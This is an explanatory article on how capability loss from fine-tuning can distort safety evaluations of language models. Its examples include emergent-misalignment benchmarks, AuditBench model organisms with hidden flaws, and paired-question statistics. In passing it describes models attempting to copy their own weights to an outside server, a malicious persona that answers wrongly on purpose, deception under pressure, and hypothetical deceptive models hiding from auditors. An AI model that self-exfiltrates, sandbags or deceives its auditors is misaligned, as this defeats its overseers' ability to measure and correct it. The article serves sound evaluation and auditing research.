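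A team may also study a training method on experimental models and test the finished product separately. Most of the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are of this kind. They wanted to know why Claude misbehaved and which data would fix it, and they applied what they learned to later production models. A large capability loss was also less likely in their most efficient experiment, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers used to train a version of the same model. However, Self-SFT has sometimes caused a large loss.

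Some trained behaviours make a capability score hard to interpret. If a model organism gives wrong answers on purpose, as the malicious persona may do, a lower MMLU score could mean that the training worked. A team could reasonably decide that the score would confuse readers, but the team could also prompt the model to drop the persona for the test or use questions that the behaviour should not affect.

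The compute required is a good reason not to measure the loss only in some cases. Running GPQA with up to 20,000 tokens per answer takes at most about 4 million tokens for one model, but about 220 million for all 56 models in *AuditBench*. The 700 questions that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used take minutes on one GPU for models with two to seven billion weights, so the researchers could run the questions on every method their agents submitted.

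These reasons are weaker when a team recommends its method for real use or releases its models for others to experiment on. Li and colleagues did both, and the AuditBench and Open Character Training models are also public. Later researchers then have to find the side effects themselves. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* did this by running standard benchmarks on models from both collections.

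## How can an unmeasured loss mislead a safety study, and what check would catch it?

A model's behavior on a safety test depends on its abilities as well as its disposition. If fine-tuning reduces those abilities, the model's safety score can rise or fall even though its disposition has not changed.

Suppose a test gives a model the chance to copy its own weights to an outside server:

recorded misbehaviour = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

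Before fine-tuning, the model tries to misbehave in 40 per cent of runs and succeeds in 90 per cent of those attempts, so the test records misbehaviour in 36 per cent of runs. After fine-tuning, it tries just as often but succeeds in only half of its attempts. The recorded rate falls to 20 per cent, and the training seems to have made the model much safer.

A loss of knowledge can also make a model seem more deceptive than it is. Suppose a test pressures a model to lie and counts every false statement as deception. The model knows 90 per cent of the facts, lies about a tenth of those, and gets the rest wrong because it doesn't know them. The test records 9 + 10 = 19 per cent deception. If fine-tuning reduces the model's knowledge to 70 per cent of the facts, the figure rises to 7 + 30 = 37 per cent, although the model still lies about only a tenth of what it knows.

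Replay is one way to test for this confound. In the alignment experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, replay restored nearly all of the 20 points lost on GPQA, and misbehaviour stayed rare. Lost ability therefore explains little of the fall in misbehaviour, unless the scenarios require some ability that GPQA does not reflect.

### When a judge mistakes inability for harm

Many safety studies use a second model to judge the answers, and it can misread those of a damaged model. For example, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

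One of the tasks was ARC, where each training answer is a single letter. Some of the trained models also answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these answers as unsafe. The share of answers it flagged rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A single letter contains no harmful information, so much of this apparent loss of safety was a change in answer format. A scoring rule that counted answers as unsafe only if they contained usable instructions could have made the same answers look safe.

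The paper recommends reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside their safety scores. It measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old language model, and found that the share of Qwen3-4B's answers flagged as harmful rose with perplexity. Reading a sample of the answers would also reveal the problem.

### Comparing methods at matched capability

A training method can also look safe because it teaches the model very little. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* therefore argues that researchers should tune each method towards a capability goal before they compare safety. Otherwise the result may depend on arbitrary choices such as the number of epochs.

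The paper illustrates this with SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA meant to preserve safety. SafeLoRA uses the weight difference between a chat model and its pretrained version as a guide to what safety training changed. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects an update onto the directions of that difference if doing so would change the update by more than a set amount.

The table gives accuracy on the trained task, followed by the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, both in per cent. For LoRA, the experimenters picked the version with the highest accuracy. For SafeLoRA, they picked both the safest version and the most accurate one.

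| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

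The safest SafeLoRA version of Llama on GSM8K cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but it gained less than 4 points in arithmetic, compared with over 22 for LoRA. Someone who looked only at safety would choose that version. The most accurate version is the fairer comparison. It nearly matched LoRA's accuracy and still halved the rate of harmful answers, so SafeLoRA has an advantage in this case. On the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of both models were less accurate than LoRA and gave more harmful answers.

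This comparison matches capability only loosely, because the methods' best accuracies can differ by several points. It also uses accuracy on the trained task, which doesn't measure other abilities and partly reflects answer format. Qwen3-8B starts at 44.4 per cent on GSM8K here but at 95.3 per cent in Twist and colleagues' experiments, so much of its gain may come from learning to format answers so the scorer can read them. A stricter comparison would also match the methods on a test of general capabilities.

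The result also depends on the choice of safety test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of harmful requests and more on another. Matching the models' capability removes one source of error, but a narrow safety test can still mislead.

### How much of emergent misalignment is lost ability?

The broadest test of the confound is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the November 2026 benchmark of emergent misalignment. Its developers trained eight open chat models on each of 13 data sets that can cause the effect, such as insecure code or wrong legal advice. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they report a shift:

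shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the shift is 0.5, because the 30-point rise is half of the 60 points between 40 and 100.

For four of the behaviours (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), the judges compare each answer with a reference, so a model that has lost knowledge can look misaligned. The developers therefore also measure capability as the average score on ARC, GSM8K and IFEval. They flag a result as possibly confounded if this average falls by more than five points while misalignment rises.

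Two models crossed that threshold on average over the 13 data sets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest shift, 0.565, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and had a shift of 0.217. The larger Gemma-3-12B had almost the same shift, 0.220, even though its capability score rose by 1.3 points, so a shift of that size can occur without lost ability.

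Two further comparisons support this. Across all combinations of model and data set, the correlation between the change in capability and the shift was −0.27 for hallucination, or about 7 per cent of the variation, and between −0.16 and −0.04 for the other three behaviours. The developers also trained control models, most on the same prompts but with good answers. The average shift on the four behaviours was 0.261 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, but the two groups' capability scores differed by only 1.5 points.

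This is good evidence that capability loss explains only a small part of the shifts in this benchmark, but not that the confound is always small. The training was gentle, with one epoch of LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, and six of the eight models changed by less than two points in capability on average. A 20-point loss like the one on GPQA could matter much more. Noise in the capability scores also weakens the correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

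The benchmark's 95 per cent intervals are narrow, for example 0.560 to 0.569 for Ministral. They cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The developers trained each model once per data set, so the intervals leave out any variation between training runs.

A safety study should also check that the model has learned the trained behaviour, or it may mistake ineffective training for resistance to misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B had a shift of only 0.001 and lost no capability, but training it on hallucinated answers did not make it hallucinate more on new subjects either. The same training gave Llama-3.3-70B a shift of 0.974. The developers suggest that LoRA had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it reached the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers.

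### Model organisms that differ in more than their flaw

Tests of auditing methods on model organisms can mislead if training had unintended effects that make the models easier or harder to audit.

In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested models from AuditBench, Open Character Training and studies of emergent misalignment. Most kept their MMLU scores but became considerably worse at following instructions, and also worse at predicting ordinary web text. Almost all also became less consistent in their preferences when choosing between outcomes. None stayed close to its original model on the full set of tests.

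The team also found that an AuditBench model trained to defer to users used its thinking blocks correctly in only 56 per cent of responses, down from 100 per cent before training. In the rest, it filled the block with junk tokens or left out the markers. When the team forced it to open a thinking block, the model still seemed able to use the block, which suggests that it had kept the ability.

Some models also repeated their training data unprompted. Several AuditBench models had learned their flaw from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 per cent had no connection to the prompt, which works out to about 6 per cent of all completions.

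Readers disputed how much this shows. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning. For the Qwen models, they had written a new chat template without thinking markers, which probably explains the broken blocks. Their main results came from Llama models. The fall from 100 to 56 per cent is therefore probably the result of another template mismatch and weak evidence of general damage.

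Another commenter argued that many of the drops were expected effects of the trained traits. A model trained to be poetic or humorous may follow precise instructions less closely, and one trained to be very good may refuse more often. The MMLU losses were small and mostly affected models of this kind. The commenter was surprised by one result, a drop in instruction following in a Llama model trained for goodness, but concluded that "fried" was too strong a word.

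One could settle part of this dispute by prompting the original model to play the same character and running IFEval on it. If the prompted model's score falls as far as the trained model's, the trait explains the loss. If the trained model's score falls further, the extra drop would be an unintended effect.

The leaked training data is a more serious problem for auditing studies, and the same commenter agreed that it matters there. Another team reported in the comments that they could exploit such leaks by generating many completions and selecting those that the model organism assigns much higher probability to than a reference model does. An auditing agent with this tool identified the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 73 per cent of the time on average. The team warns that a future deceptive model might not leak like this, so success on these models may overstate how well an auditing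 method works.

Similar traces exist inside the models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of their original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. An AI agent given these differences identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. The best agent without them did so for 39 per cent, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes weakened the trained behaviour. An interpretability method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore fail on one whose flaw arose in broader training.

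### What an adequate check includes

A before-and-after check can be small, but each part of it guards against a different mistake.

| Part of the check | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| The original model, tested in the same session with the same settings | Blaming the training for a change in the test set-up |
| A multiple-choice test, such as MMLU | Missing a loss of knowledge |
| A long-reasoning test, such as MATH or GPQA | Missing a loss that appears only in written reasoning |
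| An instruction-following test, such as IFEval | Missing a change in how the model handles requests |
| The parse rate on every test | Confusing missing or unreadable answers with wrong ones |
| Results for each question, compared in pairs | Dismissing a real loss as noise |
| Several training seeds | Treating one unusual run as typical |

Researchers should report the tests separately. If IFEval falls by 12 points while ARC and GSM8K stay the same, the average of the three falls by only 4 points, which is too small to trigger the benchmark's five-point flag.

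### How many questions are enough?

The interval formula from the previous section shows how much the size of a test matters. At 70 per cent accuracy, the 95 per cent margin is:

200 questions: 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6.4 points

MMLU, 14,042 questions: 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,042) ≈ 0.8 points

These margins apply to a single score, but a loss is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If accuracy falls from 70 to 65 per cent, the margin for the difference, assuming the scores are independent, is about 9.2 points on 200 questions and 1.1 on MMLU. A 5-point loss would be clear on MMLU, but a 200-question test would detect it less than one time in five.

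Pairing the questions narrows the margin at no extra cost. Both models answer the same questions, and many of those are easy or hard for both. The researcher can ignore every question on which the result stays the same and count only the switches. If b is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, c the share that go from wrong to right, and n the number of questions, then:

loss = b − c

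margin = 1.96 × √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose that, of 200 questions, 14 go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 questions, or 5 points. With b = 0.07 and c = 0.02, the margin is 4.1 points, less than half the earlier figure. The loss exceeds this margin, so it is distinguishable from noise. The 18 switches alone support the same conclusion. If training had no effect, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

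Pairing helps less when the models disagree on more questions. If 30 questions go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net loss is still 5 points, but the margin grows to 6.9. If the two models agree no more often than chance, pairing doesn't help, and the margin returns to 9.2. Having both models answer each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from random sampling.

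By the same arithmetic, a study needs about 270 paired questions to detect a true 5-point loss four times out of five, if switches are as rare as in the first example. If it treats the scores as independent, it needs about 1,370 questions per model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* bases its five-point flag on fairly small tests, with 500 questions from ARC and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval. At 70 per cent accuracy on all three, the margin of error for the change in a single fine-tuned model's average could be as large as 4.6 points. The flag can therefore catch a large loss, but a model that does not trigger it may still have lost a few points.

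### Why one training run is not enough

More questions or better pairing can show that a particular model has lost an ability. To show that the training method causes the loss, researchers need to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

The random seed used in training can change safety scores substantially. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on two general instruction sets, five times each, and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights complied with 73 per cent of the requests after training with one seed and 82 per cent with another. A team that trained only one model with each of two methods could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the method. Scores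 also varied between repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model, generally more than between repeated tests of the original model.

Capability scores also vary between seeds, especially when the loss is large. Joshi and colleagues used three seeds, and the standard deviation of the average score on old abilities was 0.3 points after chemistry training and 1.7 points after bar-examination training.

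### A smaller set of tests

Running a full set of benchmarks on every trained model can take a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for three benchmarks that would lead to the same choice of training settings as all nine. On the chemistry task, 23 of the 84 possible sets of three did so for both SFT and self-distillation.

From these 23 sets, they chose the one made up of MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful prompts. They then used it to choose settings for tool use and the bar examination, where it again matched the full suite for both methods. The result depended little on which set they chose, since 12 of the 23 matched the full suite in every case and the rest lost at most 1.4 points of combined learning and retention. Choosing settings with the three tests takes 1,303 questions per model instead of 3,273.

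This result concerns the choice of settings, which depends on the average loss. The three tests can still miss a loss in one ability. With the settings chosen for chemistry, SFT lowered the average over the three tests by 1.5 points, close to the 1.4-point drop over all nine. But the score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell by 9 points, and none of the three tests measures that ability. A safety study that uses these three tests should add IFEval.
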